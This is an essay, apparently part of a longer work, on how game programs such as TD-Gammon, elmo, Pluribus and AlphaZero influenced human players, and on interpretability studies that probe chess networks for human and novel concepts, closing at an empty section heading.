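Here $Y_t$ is the forecast at step $t$, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the change in the weights that would raise forecast $Y_k$ fastest. If the forecast rises from one step to the next, the update raises the forecasts for the positions that led there. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes the correction weaker for earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next forecast.

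A network given only the positions of the checkers reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. Tesauro gave TD-Gammon additional features that encoded expert concepts, such as the strength of a blockade, so it started with some human knowledge, unlike AlphaGo Zero.

It came close to the best players but lost all of these series. The last result comes from *TD-Gammon*, an online encyclopedia article, and the others from Tesauro.

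| Date | Opponents | Games | Result for TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 points |
| 1992 | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 points |
| By 1995 | Robertie | 40 | −1 point |
| 1998 | The world champion | 100 | −8 points |

Luck makes such short series hard to interpret. In 1997 two leading players each played 300 games against Jellyfish, a commercial program modelled on TD-Gammon. One finished 58 points ahead and the other 58 behind. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (Tesauro, 2002) rates TD-Gammon above the best humans when the program searches a short way ahead, but nobody had shown this in the early 1990s.

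Its moves had already convinced some experts. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, told Tesauro that "its positional judgment is far better than mine". Woolsey thought people still had an edge in technical positions that they could calculate, whereas against the chess computers of the time their edge was in positional judgment.

### Settling the question with rollouts

Players compared the two plays with rollouts. In a rollout, a program finishes the game thousands of times from the position after each candidate play, with different dice, and averages the results. The average, in points per game, is the play's equity. Robertie published TD-Gammon's rollouts of the opening rolls in a magazine in 1992, and they favored splitting. According to Tesauro, a few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and others copied them until slotting had virtually disappeared.

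Tesauro overstates the change. Keith (2006), in *Backgammon Openings*, sampled about 2,500 games for each roll from an internet server between 1994 and 2004. Most of the players were advanced or expert, and between a fifth and a third of them still slotted. Woolsey (1995), in *Opening Rolls*, was also more cautious. He called the two plays about equal for a 2-1, and the split slightly better for a 5-1 and clearly better for a 4-1.

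The differences are small enough for chance to hide them. The error in an average of $n$ games is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single result. The frequencies of double and triple wins in *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, a set made with GNU Backgammon in 2006, imply a $\sigma$ of about 1.4 points, so an average of 1,296 games could easily be off by 0.04 points. Woolsey recalled in the online magazine GammOnLine (2000) that a rollout of this length had once ranked an inferior play first, and that it took more than 5,000 games to reveal the mistake.

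The 2006 rollouts used 46,656 games for each play and a correction for lucky dice, which reduced the error to less than 0.001.

| Roll | Equity of slot | Equity of split | Better play | Players who slotted, 1994–2004 | Players who split, 1994–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 | Slot, by 0.0043 | 35.6% | 60.1% |
| 4-1 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 | Split, by 0.0087 | 20.3% | 74.5% |
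| 5-1 | −0.0031 | +0.0056 | Split, by 0.0087 | 23.8% | 72.8% |

So the players who followed the early programs and gave up slotting with a 2-1 were making a small mistake. Even the larger differences would amount to a loss of less than one point in 100 games that began with that roll.

Some top players had suspected from the start that the rollouts were flawed. When the opponent hits a slotted checker, the player has three checkers far behind and more often ends up in a back game, which means holding points in the opponent's home area and waiting for a late hit. The early programs played back games badly. A program's mistakes tend to cancel out when two plays lead to similar positions, but slotting led to back games more often, so the rollouts made it look worse than it was. Woolsey wrote in 2000 that this weakness might be enough to reverse the verdict on the 2-1. As programs got better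 at back games, slotting gained value with all three rolls, and the verdict on the 2-1 was reversed.

### Reasons for the new plays

Experts could explain the results quite well. Robertie explained them by where the other checker lands. With a 4-1, it lands on the 9-point, and 30 of the player's 36 possible next rolls then make a good blocking point, so there is little need to risk the slot. With a 2-1, it lands on the 11-point, where it helps much less, so the slot is worth the risk. Robertie drew the general rule that players should take fewer risks when more of their next rolls will improve the position anyway.

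A player can apply that rule to positions that no one has rolled out, but it doesn't fit the 2006 figures perfectly. Robertie considers slotting a reasonable alternative with a 5-1, because the other checker lands on the crowded 8-point and adds almost nothing there, but clearly wrong with a 4-1. But the GNU Backgammon rollouts give the same difference, 0.0087 points, for both rolls.

A more original idea was to split with a 5-2, using the 2 to move a checker from the 24-point to the 22-point. All 16 experts Robertie surveyed in 1984 instead brought two checkers down from the 13-point. Textbooks warned against the split because a roll of double 5s would hit both far checkers at once. That happens only once in 36 rolls, and the 2006 rollouts put the split ahead by 0.0055 points. By then it had become common, with 42.7% of the players in Keith's sample choosing it.

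TD-Gammon also found bigger improvements later in the game. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester rolled double 4s and made a play that three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon instead advanced both rear checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point, which players considered a weaker defensive position. Its rollout estimated the gain at nearly a tenth of a point. Tesauro reports that experts came to value the 17-point more highly as a result, but the rollout was not an independent test because TD-Gammon was evaluating its own move.

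Players first learned from published analysis, including *Learning from the Machine* (1993), Robertie's short book about playing TD-Gammon. TD-Gammon never went on sale, so most players could not test their own ideas until Jellyfish came out. Woolsey thought the average tournament player then improved greatly, and that players came to care more about the race and less about tidy structures. But he wondered whether the programs favored races and quick attacks partly because they played those positions better.

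### The elmo castle in shogi

Shogi resembles chess, but players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. They protect the king with a group of pieces called a castle. A player decides early whether to leave the rook on its starting file (static rook) or move it sideways toward the other edge of the board (ranging rook). Static-rook players often responded to a ranging rook by moving the king into a corner behind several defenders. That castle is very solid but takes many moves to build.

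The program elmo won the World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2017. It tended to use a castle that was quicker to build against a ranging rook, in which the king has a silver general beside it and a gold general directly behind it. Noboru Kosaku's *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, a study of AI's influence on professional openings, shows Sota Fujii winning with this castle in an official game in November 2018. Players named the castle after the program, and several books about it followed. Kosaku doesn't count how many professionals used it.

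Another formation, the gangi, dates from the Edo period, and professionals had mostly abandoned it in recent decades. The program Ponanza Chainer won with it at the same championship. Kosaku found 23 official games with the gangi in the year to March 2017 and 120 in the following year, most of them after the championship. The timing makes the program's influence likely. The gangi is less solid than the usual castle, but it has the advantage that the king can escape to either side.

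Players thought that a third formation, which advances two gold generals against a ranging rook, suited only handicap games. Ponanza Chainer attacked with it in an even game in 2017 and won easily, and professionals later adopted it.

These programs are a less direct test of self-play than TD-Gammon or AlphaZero. In the early 2010s, many leading shogi programs learned from human games, and elmo consisted of an evaluation function and an opening book used with a conventional search. But professionals could learn from a superhuman program's moves whether or not it had started from the rules alone.

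Shogi professionals also kept playing ranging-rook openings, despite the programs' evaluations. Several strong programs lower their evaluation by 100 to 200 points as soon as a player moves the rook across, and the top programs rarely play these openings. Kosaku's counts imply that ranging-rook openings fell from 52% of professional games in 2011 to 42% in 2015. But according to Kosaku, the programs began to influence openings in about 2015, after this decline, and the share then stayed between 40% and 46%.

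Kosaku's explanation is that ranging-rook games last longer and give both players more chances to make mistakes, so a slight early disadvantage matters less between people than between programs. Fujii's games fit this explanation. They averaged 95 to 108 moves in the main static-rook openings in 2021, and 105 to 133 against the various ranging-rook openings from 2019 to 2021. However, these are the games of one exceptional player, and their length doesn't show that the side that was behind recovered more often.

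### Pluribus and the donk bet

In Texas hold'em poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five others, which the dealer reveals between rounds of betting. A player can fold, call (match the current bet) or raise. A player makes a donk bet by calling to end one round and then betting first in the next. Players traditionally considered this a mistake because the opponent who bet last round will often bet again, so it seemed better to wait for that bet, which might be a bluff, and then decide whether to raise.

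*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that the program Pluribus, which learned six-player poker without any human games, made donk bets "far more often" than professionals, but doesn't give either frequency. A player makes a donk bet by opening a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call. Pluribus also tried limping, which means just calling the compulsory opening bet (the big blind), and gradually gave it up except from the seat that has already paid half of that bet. This matches conventional advice.

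Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, all of whom had won more than $1 million. After a correction for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. This is good evidence that its strategy as a whole worked, but doesn't show how much the donk bets contributed.

Players can explain why a donk bet is sometimes right. A player who called before the first shared cards appeared is more likely than the raiser to hold middling cards such as a 7 and a 6, so shared cards of 8, 5 and 4 help the caller more. The raiser may then be too cautious to bet, and a caller who waits for the raiser to bet could miss a chance to win more money.

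Scientific American's *Humans Fold* suggested that people could start learning from such strategies. Noam Brown, one of the program's developers, said these strategies might change how professionals play, according to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*. However, there is no good evidence that professionals began making more donk bets because of Pluribus. Its developers also withheld the code to protect online poker, so players could not use it to analyze their own hands.

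### Learning from a poker solver

Players can study such questions with a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play for a given situation. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A player typically enters the shared cards, the hands each side might hold and the permitted bet sizes. The solver returns how often to bet, call or fold with each hand. Like a Go engine, it can show when a move makes sense without giving the reasons.

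Many poker programs, including Pluribus, use counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays a hand against itself, then calculates, for each of one player's decisions, how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It adds these differences to a running total for each action, called its regret, and chooses actions with higher regret more often. In a simple version, if betting has a regret of 30 and checking (passing without a bet) has 10, the program bets 75% of the time in the next round of training.

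A solver that works this way trains by self-play, but its result is closer to the answer to a calculation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium, which cannot lose on average if the players alternate seats. Another accurate method would give an equally safe strategy, whether or not it used self-play. TD-Gammon's preference for splitting, by contrast, depended partly on which positions it had learned to play well. With six players, the solver's strategy is no longer guaranteed not to lose on average, so Brown and Sandholm rely on results against professionals instead.

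Equilibrium play also makes a solver's advice harder to turn into a rule. If an equilibrium strategy sometimes bets and sometimes checks with the same hand, both choices must earn the same on average, or the player would gain by always taking the better one. A professional who never makes a donk bet with that hand may therefore lose nothing until opponents notice and adjust.

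## Finding human concepts and new concepts inside AlphaZero

Engines and solvers don't explain their moves, but researchers with access to a program's neural network can look for reasons in its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it processes a position. Researchers at DeepMind and Google did this with AlphaZero, looking first for ideas that chess players already had and later for ones they might lack.

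### Probing for human concepts

AlphaZero trained without human games, so it could not have copied concepts such as king safety from people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether AlphaZero had developed such concepts anyway, using ones that a computer can calculate from any position. Some, such as mobility and threats, were parts of Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

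They then trained a linear probe for each concept. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of the network, and training looks for weights that bring the sum as close as possible to the concept's value. It minimises

$$\sum_i \left(w^{\top}z_i + b - c_i\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here $z_i$ contains the activations in position $i$, $c_i$ is the concept's value there, $w$ contains the weights and $b$ is a constant. The last term is a constant $\lambda$ times the L1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. It pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on relatively few neurons. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns the weighted sum of activations, plus $b$, into a probability. The researchers trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others.

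The probes had to be simple, because a more flexible probe could compute a concept from the pieces on the board by itself, and its success would reveal little about AlphaZero. The researchers also tried to read each concept from the raw board input and from a network with random weights. Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from either of these, so the difference must have come from training.

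Probes can find a concept in AlphaZero's activations even if the concept doesn't affect its play. One example is Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which adjusts the value of pieces according to what else is on the board. Probes could read it from early layers but not from the last one, and it added almost nothing to a prediction of AlphaZero's evaluations. McGrath and colleagues stress that probing finds correlations. To show that a concept influences a move, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the move changes.

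The errors of one probe, which predicted Stockfish's overall score, also suggest that AlphaZero's network looks ahead a little on its own. In all 12 positions where the probe most overrated White, Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore this because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for the coming loss, so the probe's prediction favored White more than Stockfish's score did.

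### When the concepts appeared

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing for every layer and for versions of the network saved during a million training steps. Most concepts were hard to detect until about step 32,000, and then the probes' scores rose quickly. Scores typically rose through the early layers and levelled off around the tenth of 20 layers.

The researchers also tested which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Material and space mattered first, after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after 8,000 steps and became important at about 32,000. By step 128,000, the values AlphaZero implicitly gave the pieces were close to those in chess textbooks.

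Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, reached a similar view before seeing these results. He studied games between versions from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely and lost all 100 games to the one from step 32,000. The version from step 64,000 handled king safety better, and the one from step 128,000 was better at predicting which attacks would work.

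Some concepts became harder to detect in AlphaZero's network as it improved. Stockfish 8's threat scores matched the network's activations less closely late in training, and Stockfish's material scores became harder to predict from the later layers. AlphaZero may have developed better versions of these concepts than people have, or its versions may only be better than Stockfish's formulas, which roughly approximate what a grandmaster means by a threat.

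### AlphaZero's openings and human history

AlphaZero's opening moves changed most between about steps 25,000 and 60,000, around the time many concepts became readable. McGrath and colleagues compared this development with five centuries of recorded human games. They measured the variety of White's first moves by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m$$

Here $p_m$ is the share or probability of move $m$. If $n$ moves are equally likely, the entropy is $\log_2 n$, so an entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to $2^H$ equally likely moves.

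| | Entropy at first | Entropy later |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, over a million training steps | 4.32 bits (20 moves) | 2.86 bits (about 7 moves) |
| People, from 1400–1800 to the late twentieth century | 0.33 bits (about 1.3 moves) | 1.87 bits (about 3.7 moves) |

White has 20 legal first moves, and an untrained network treats them all alike. AlphaZero gradually dropped the bad ones. Human players at first overwhelmingly preferred moving the king's pawn to e4, and later added alternatives such as d4, c4 and Nf3.

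The contrast is partly due to AlphaZero's record beginning with random play, whereas early chess books and databases mostly preserve the games of fairly strong players. The figures for AlphaZero are also its policy network's probabilities before any search, learned from quick games with deliberate randomness. They don't show that AlphaZero would vary its first move that much in a serious match.

### Why separate training runs preferred different moves

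Two training runs can use the same method and still produce programs that play different moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at the Spanish opening, in which White has played e4, Nf3 and Bb5, and Black has played e5 and Nc6. Many experts consider Nf6 (the Berlin Defence) and a6 equally good replies for Black.

| Training run | Probability of Nf6 | Probability of a6 |
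|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

AlphaZero's training method may explain why the preferences were so strong. If the network happens to give Nf6 a slightly higher probability than a6 early on, the search runs more simulations of it. Training then moves the network's probabilities toward the search's visit counts, so the next round starts with a stronger preference for Nf6. Later searches would probably reverse this trend if a6 were clearly better, but nothing reverses it when the moves are about equally good. McGrath and colleagues found that the preference formed early and quickly, which fits this explanation.

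AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin in its published games may therefore have been due to chance in one training run rather than a discovery about the opening. A preference that appears in every run is better evidence that a move is good.

The human concepts varied less between training runs than the openings did. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that concepts developed in a remarkably similar way in a second run. Different versions of AlphaZero can therefore share much of their understanding of chess and still choose different moves.

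### Searching for concepts without human labels

A linear probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. McGrath and colleagues also split AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without using predefined concepts, but could not explain most of the patterns in later layers. Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in those layers, using AlphaZero's choices as a guide.

The researchers first selected positions likely to involve advanced ideas. They took two strong versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 Elo points above the other, and kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the versions' policy networks preferred different moves. A 75-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 61%, so the weaker version was already very good, and any idea that distinguished the two was probably learned late in training.

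For each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search and compared its chosen line with one that had a lower estimated value or fewer visits. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about the same, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They assumed that each remaining choice had a reason that would show up as a direction in the activations.

They looked for the vector $v$ with the smallest L1 norm that ranks the chosen line at least as high as the inferior line at every step:

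$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and inferior lines, and $T$ is the length of the lines. The product $v\cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. If a concept concerns only one player, the researchers compare every second step.

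As written, the formula has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every condition and has the smallest possible norm. The calculation therefore needs another requirement, such as a minimum gap between the two lines.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, both lines are two moves long, and the chosen line must score at least 1 more than the inferior line at each step. All the numbers are invented.

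| Step | Chosen line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |

To test a candidate vector, multiply it by each difference.

| Candidate $v$ | Gap at step 1 | Gap at step 2 | L1 norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | Fails at step 1 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Works |
| (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Works, with the smallest norm |

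The method picks (0.5, 0), which uses only the first neuron. The researchers minimise the L1 norm because they want a concept to contain no irrelevant information, and a small L1 norm tends to leave out neurons that aren't needed.

But the first neuron might have separated these two lines by coincidence, so Schut and colleagues also compared the chosen line with inferior lines that branch off later. Suppose another inferior line in the example shares the first move and then reaches (5, 1) at step 2. Its difference from the chosen line is (0, 2), so the first neuron has the same value in both. The smallest vector that satisfies all three conditions is (0.5, 0.5), which uses both neurons.

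In a real layer, coincidences are hard to avoid. The final layer of AlphaZero's main network has 16,384 neurons. If irrelevant neurons were equally likely to favor either line at each step, about 1 in 1,024 would favor the chosen line in all ten steps of a ten-move comparison, or about 16 neurons in total. Successive positions are also similar, so a neuron that favors one line at one step will often favor it at the next, which makes coincidences more likely. The later branches remove some of these false matches, but finding a vector for one position is still weak evidence of a concept.

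A vector is more convincing if it also separates good lines from inferior ones in other positions. Schut and colleagues searched for such positions, which they called prototypes. In one, Black's king is weak on f8, and White's queen and rooks are ready to attack. Most players would continue with Rxh5. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1 and begins moving its pieces to the queenside, although this relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond. The researchers say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

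### Do AlphaZero's games contain more than human games?

A concept that is new in AlphaZero's training may already be familiar to people. To see whether grandmasters might have something to learn from AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues ran positions from its games and from grandmaster games through its network. For each layer, they put the activations from 17,184 positions into a matrix, one row per position, and calculated its rank.

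The rank is the number of independent directions needed to build all the rows. The rows (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) have rank 1 because they all lie along one line. Adding (1, 1) raises the rank to 2.

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Difference | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board input | 730 | 728 | −2 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the last layer of the main network | 7,857 | 8,269 | 412 | 16,384 |
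| Layer 23, in the part that outputs move probabilities | 6,544 | 6,771 | 227 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games had a rank about 5% higher than human games at layer 19 and 3% higher at layer 23. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts missing from human games, and focused on these two layers.

The difference might instead arise because AlphaZero's games contain a wider range of positions. Schut and colleagues argue against this because the input rank of its games was slightly lower. But the input ranks may have been close to their maximum. There are 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, and pawns can't stand on the first or last row, which leaves 736 possible combinations of piece and square. The ranks were 730 and 728, so almost all of these combinations probably appeared in both samples. The samples could still differ greatly in how often the pieces formed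 unusual arrangements.

AlphaZero's network also trained on its own games, so it may represent positions from those games in more detail. A network trained on grandmaster games might give human positions the higher rank. The test therefore compares how AlphaZero represents the two sets of games, which is not quite the same as comparing its knowledge with human knowledge.

Rank is a poor measure of how many concepts a network has. A direction in which the activations barely vary counts as much as one in which they vary widely. One concept can take up several directions, and a network can fit in more concepts than it has directions, for example by placing three concepts at different angles in a plane. The ranks also don't show how much the two sets of directions overlap, so AlphaZero's 8,269 directions may not include all 7,857 from the human games. The ranks gave the researchers a reason to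 look for new concepts in these layers, but showing that there are any would take more specific evidence.

### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

The search for vectors produced many candidates. Some represented familiar ideas, and others worked in only one position. Schut and colleagues applied two filters, the first of which was teachability. If a vector represents useful knowledge, a learner that studies some of its prototypes should do better on the rest.

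The learner was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but seemed not to have learned the concept. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version whose move matched the final AlphaZero's first choice in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets.

During training, the student adjusted its move probabilities to match those of the final AlphaZero, its teacher. The training measured the remaining mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

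$$\text{loss} = \sum_{x}\sum_a \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability a network assigns to move $a$ in position $x$, and the first sum runs over the training prototypes. The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. The researchers then counted how often the two networks ranked the same move first on the unseen prototypes.

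After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play. They could not have done this by memorising the answers, because the test used different positions.

Training on any positions from a stronger program might help, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less on the concept's prototypes. However, students trained on prototypes also did better on the random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good general training material, perhaps because they are richer or more difficult positions. If students improved more on a concept's prototypes than on other positions of similar difficulty, that would be evidence that the concept is distinct.

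This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers say the figure depends on their rule for choosing a student, so it isn't simply the share of concepts that students tried and failed to learn. A removed candidate may still affect AlphaZero's play.

Whether an earlier AlphaZero can learn a concept is also an imperfect guide to whether people can. The student has the same design as its teacher and learned chess the same way. It is also given the teacher's probability for every legal move, while the four grandmasters who later studied the surviving concepts saw AlphaZero's chosen line in a handful of puzzles.

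### The novelty score

The second filter was the novelty score, which tests whether a concept vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. Schut and colleagues found the main directions in the activations from each set of games and tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first $k$ of them:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

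Here $u_i^{\text{human}}$ and $u_i^{\text{AZ}}$ are the main directions from the human games and AlphaZero's games, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the weights with which each set best reconstructs $v$. The score is the reconstruction error using the human games minus the error using AlphaZero's.

In the two-neuron example, the final vector was (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the main direction in human games is (1, 0), while in AlphaZero's games both neurons rise together. The closest point along the human direction is (0.5, 0), which leaves an error of 0.25. AlphaZero's direction rebuilds the vector exactly, so the novelty score is 0.25. With two different directions from each set, both sets could rebuild any vector in this plane, and the score would be zero. The score thus depends on $k$. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the human ones for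 every $k$ they tried.

This removed another 27.1% of the concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The novelty filter may have been too lenient. The concept vectors came from AlphaZero's own games and searches, so they would probably fit those games better than human games even if the ideas were familiar. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also pass. Scoring well-known human concepts with the same filter would help show how often familiar ideas pass.

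To see how the surviving concepts relate to familiar ones, the researchers also built a network linking them. The concept they describe in most detail was connected to gaining space and recapturing material, two ideas any strong player knows. They concluded that AlphaZero often combines known ideas in ways that break with human principles. This is plausible, and it suggests a high novelty score usually indicates an unfamiliar combination rather than an idea with no human counterpart.

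### Straight directions and mixed concepts

Both the probes and the discovery method assume that a network represents a concept as a straight direction in its activations. Many experiments support this assumption, but researchers may have to look for the right concept to find its direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes at first failed to identify whether each square was black, white or empty, while more flexible probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Linear probes later succeeded when researchers used them to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

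If a linear probe fails, that therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the concept, or even that it represents the concept in a complicated way. In their conclusion, Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed concepts that don't lie along a straight direction. One advantage of their method is that nobody has to choose the right human label first.

The other main assumption is that one concept explains each plan. But a plan to attack on the kingside might also gain space and prevent an exchange of queens. In the two-neuron example, the method would return the vector (0.5, 0.5) whether there was one idea that needs both neurons or two separate ideas that both favor the chosen line.

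If gaining space and avoiding the exchange always occur together in the prototypes, students can improve on the test positions without anyone knowing which idea helped. The researchers tried to avoid vectors that mix concepts by adding later branches and keeping the vectors sparse. They suggest that future work could look for several concepts in each plan.

### Human concepts in deeper layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues applied a version of Schut and colleagues' method to a 270-million-parameter chess network that played at grandmaster level without search. The network had learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of self-play. They used 1,500 expert-labelled positions to look for six human concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the center.

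Lomasov and colleagues' vectors detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy was typically between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers become increasingly alien. McGrath and colleagues had also found that some concepts faded in AlphaZero's later layers. But the last layers have to select a move and may discard information that is no longer needed, so the fading of a concept doesn't show that an unfamiliar one has replaced it.

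The team also tested the vectors on 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the center. The paper reports an overall drop of 10–20%, but across its three detection methods and six concepts, the drop ranged from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network had memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. But the vectors were also learned from ordinary chess positions, so they may reflect details that accompany an outpost in ordinary chess but not in Chess960, even if the network recognised the outpost in both.

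### Tracing a move through Leela

Researchers can also intervene in a network to see what influences its choice of move. Leela Chess Zero is convenient for this because its code and networks are public. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split the activity of a Leela network into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any square. They then suppressed features one at a time and measured how the probability of a move changed.

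Many features had clear meanings. One responded to enemy pieces that a pawn could capture. This description was correct in 97.0% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in 86.6% of the cases the description covered. More complicated features were harder to interpret. For one that seemed to represent a checkmate threat by the opponent's queen, the corresponding figures were 67.0% and 10.0%. The description may be too broad, with different features responding to different kinds of threat.

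Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while single neurons averaged 2.05. The low score for single neurons is a problem for any method that treats them as natural units. Schut and colleagues' vectors can combine neurons, but minimizing the L1 norm favors vectors that use few of them.

In one position, White could give checkmate immediately with Qxh7. Without search, Leela's network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defensive duties around White's g2 pawn. Even a brief search would have found the checkmate. Researchers can use features in this way to explain mistakes as well as good moves, although the explanations still rely on human descriptions of the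 features.

Other researchers, including Cruz (2025) in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, have found that chess networks look ahead to some extent on their own. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in Leela, learned preferences can override this look-ahead. A network may therefore contain the information needed to find the best move and still play another. Researchers have also linked smaller parts of networks to particular habits. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Litman's work on a single component that suppresses aimless knight moves in Maia-3, a small chess network.

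### Putting concepts into words

Schut and colleagues' method produces vectors and puzzles, and people have to describe the concepts. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write the descriptions. Their method, BinProp, finds motifs in positions without looking inside a chess engine. A language model proposes a motif as a short program that checks whether a position has some property. BinProp keeps the motif if it is more common in winning positions than in losing ones and doesn't overlap too much with existing motifs. For example, the player to move was ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions but only 5.5% of the losing ones.

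To explain a move, BinProp compares positions that follow it with positions that follow a weaker alternative, much as Schut and colleagues compared lines in AlphaZero's search. It then selects motifs that distinguish the two sets. The researchers tested whether these motifs also worked on new positions.

The test included positions reached by playing the good move and then making a later mistake, which help catch false explanations. In one case, a model's explanation was that Black had a pawn on d6 after the better move but not after the alternative. The pawn was still on d6 when a later mistake lost the advantage, so it could not explain why the first move was good.

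Each motif's score was its lowest accuracy across three sets of positions: those where the advantage remained, those after the weaker move, and those after a later mistake. When Press and Golubev simply asked the language model Fable 5 for motifs, it scored 3.1% on average. With BinProp it scored 29.6%, the best result among eight models. Despite this large improvement, the score was still low, so most explanations remained unreliable in new positions.

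Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from the two approaches and preferred BinProp's 59.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so this preference could have been due to chance. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time.

A motif can also be accurate without helping a player. One motif applies when the percentage of legal moves that would put the moved piece in danger is at least 12 points higher for the opponent than for the player. A computer can calculate this easily, but nobody could work it out for each candidate move during a game. A player would need a simpler idea behind it, such as restricting the opponent's pieces.

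BinProp also found useful motifs in Go without further tuning. Earlier, *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used comments on 10,000 games to test whether linear probes inside Go networks could predict which Go terms a human commentator would use. Like McGrath and colleagues' approach, this one has to start with human terms.

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) instead broke KataGo's evaluations down into the effects of groups of stones. Relatively few groups had much influence, but most of those contained many stones. A player can't easily learn a lesson that depends on the exact placement of so many stones, because the same arrangement will rarely come up again.

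## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

To test whether people could learn the concepts that passed both filters, Schut and colleagues turned them into puzzles for four of the world's best chess players. All four did better after studying AlphaZero's solutions, but the study was very small and had no control group, and the published figures make the result look more certain than it is.

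### The three phases

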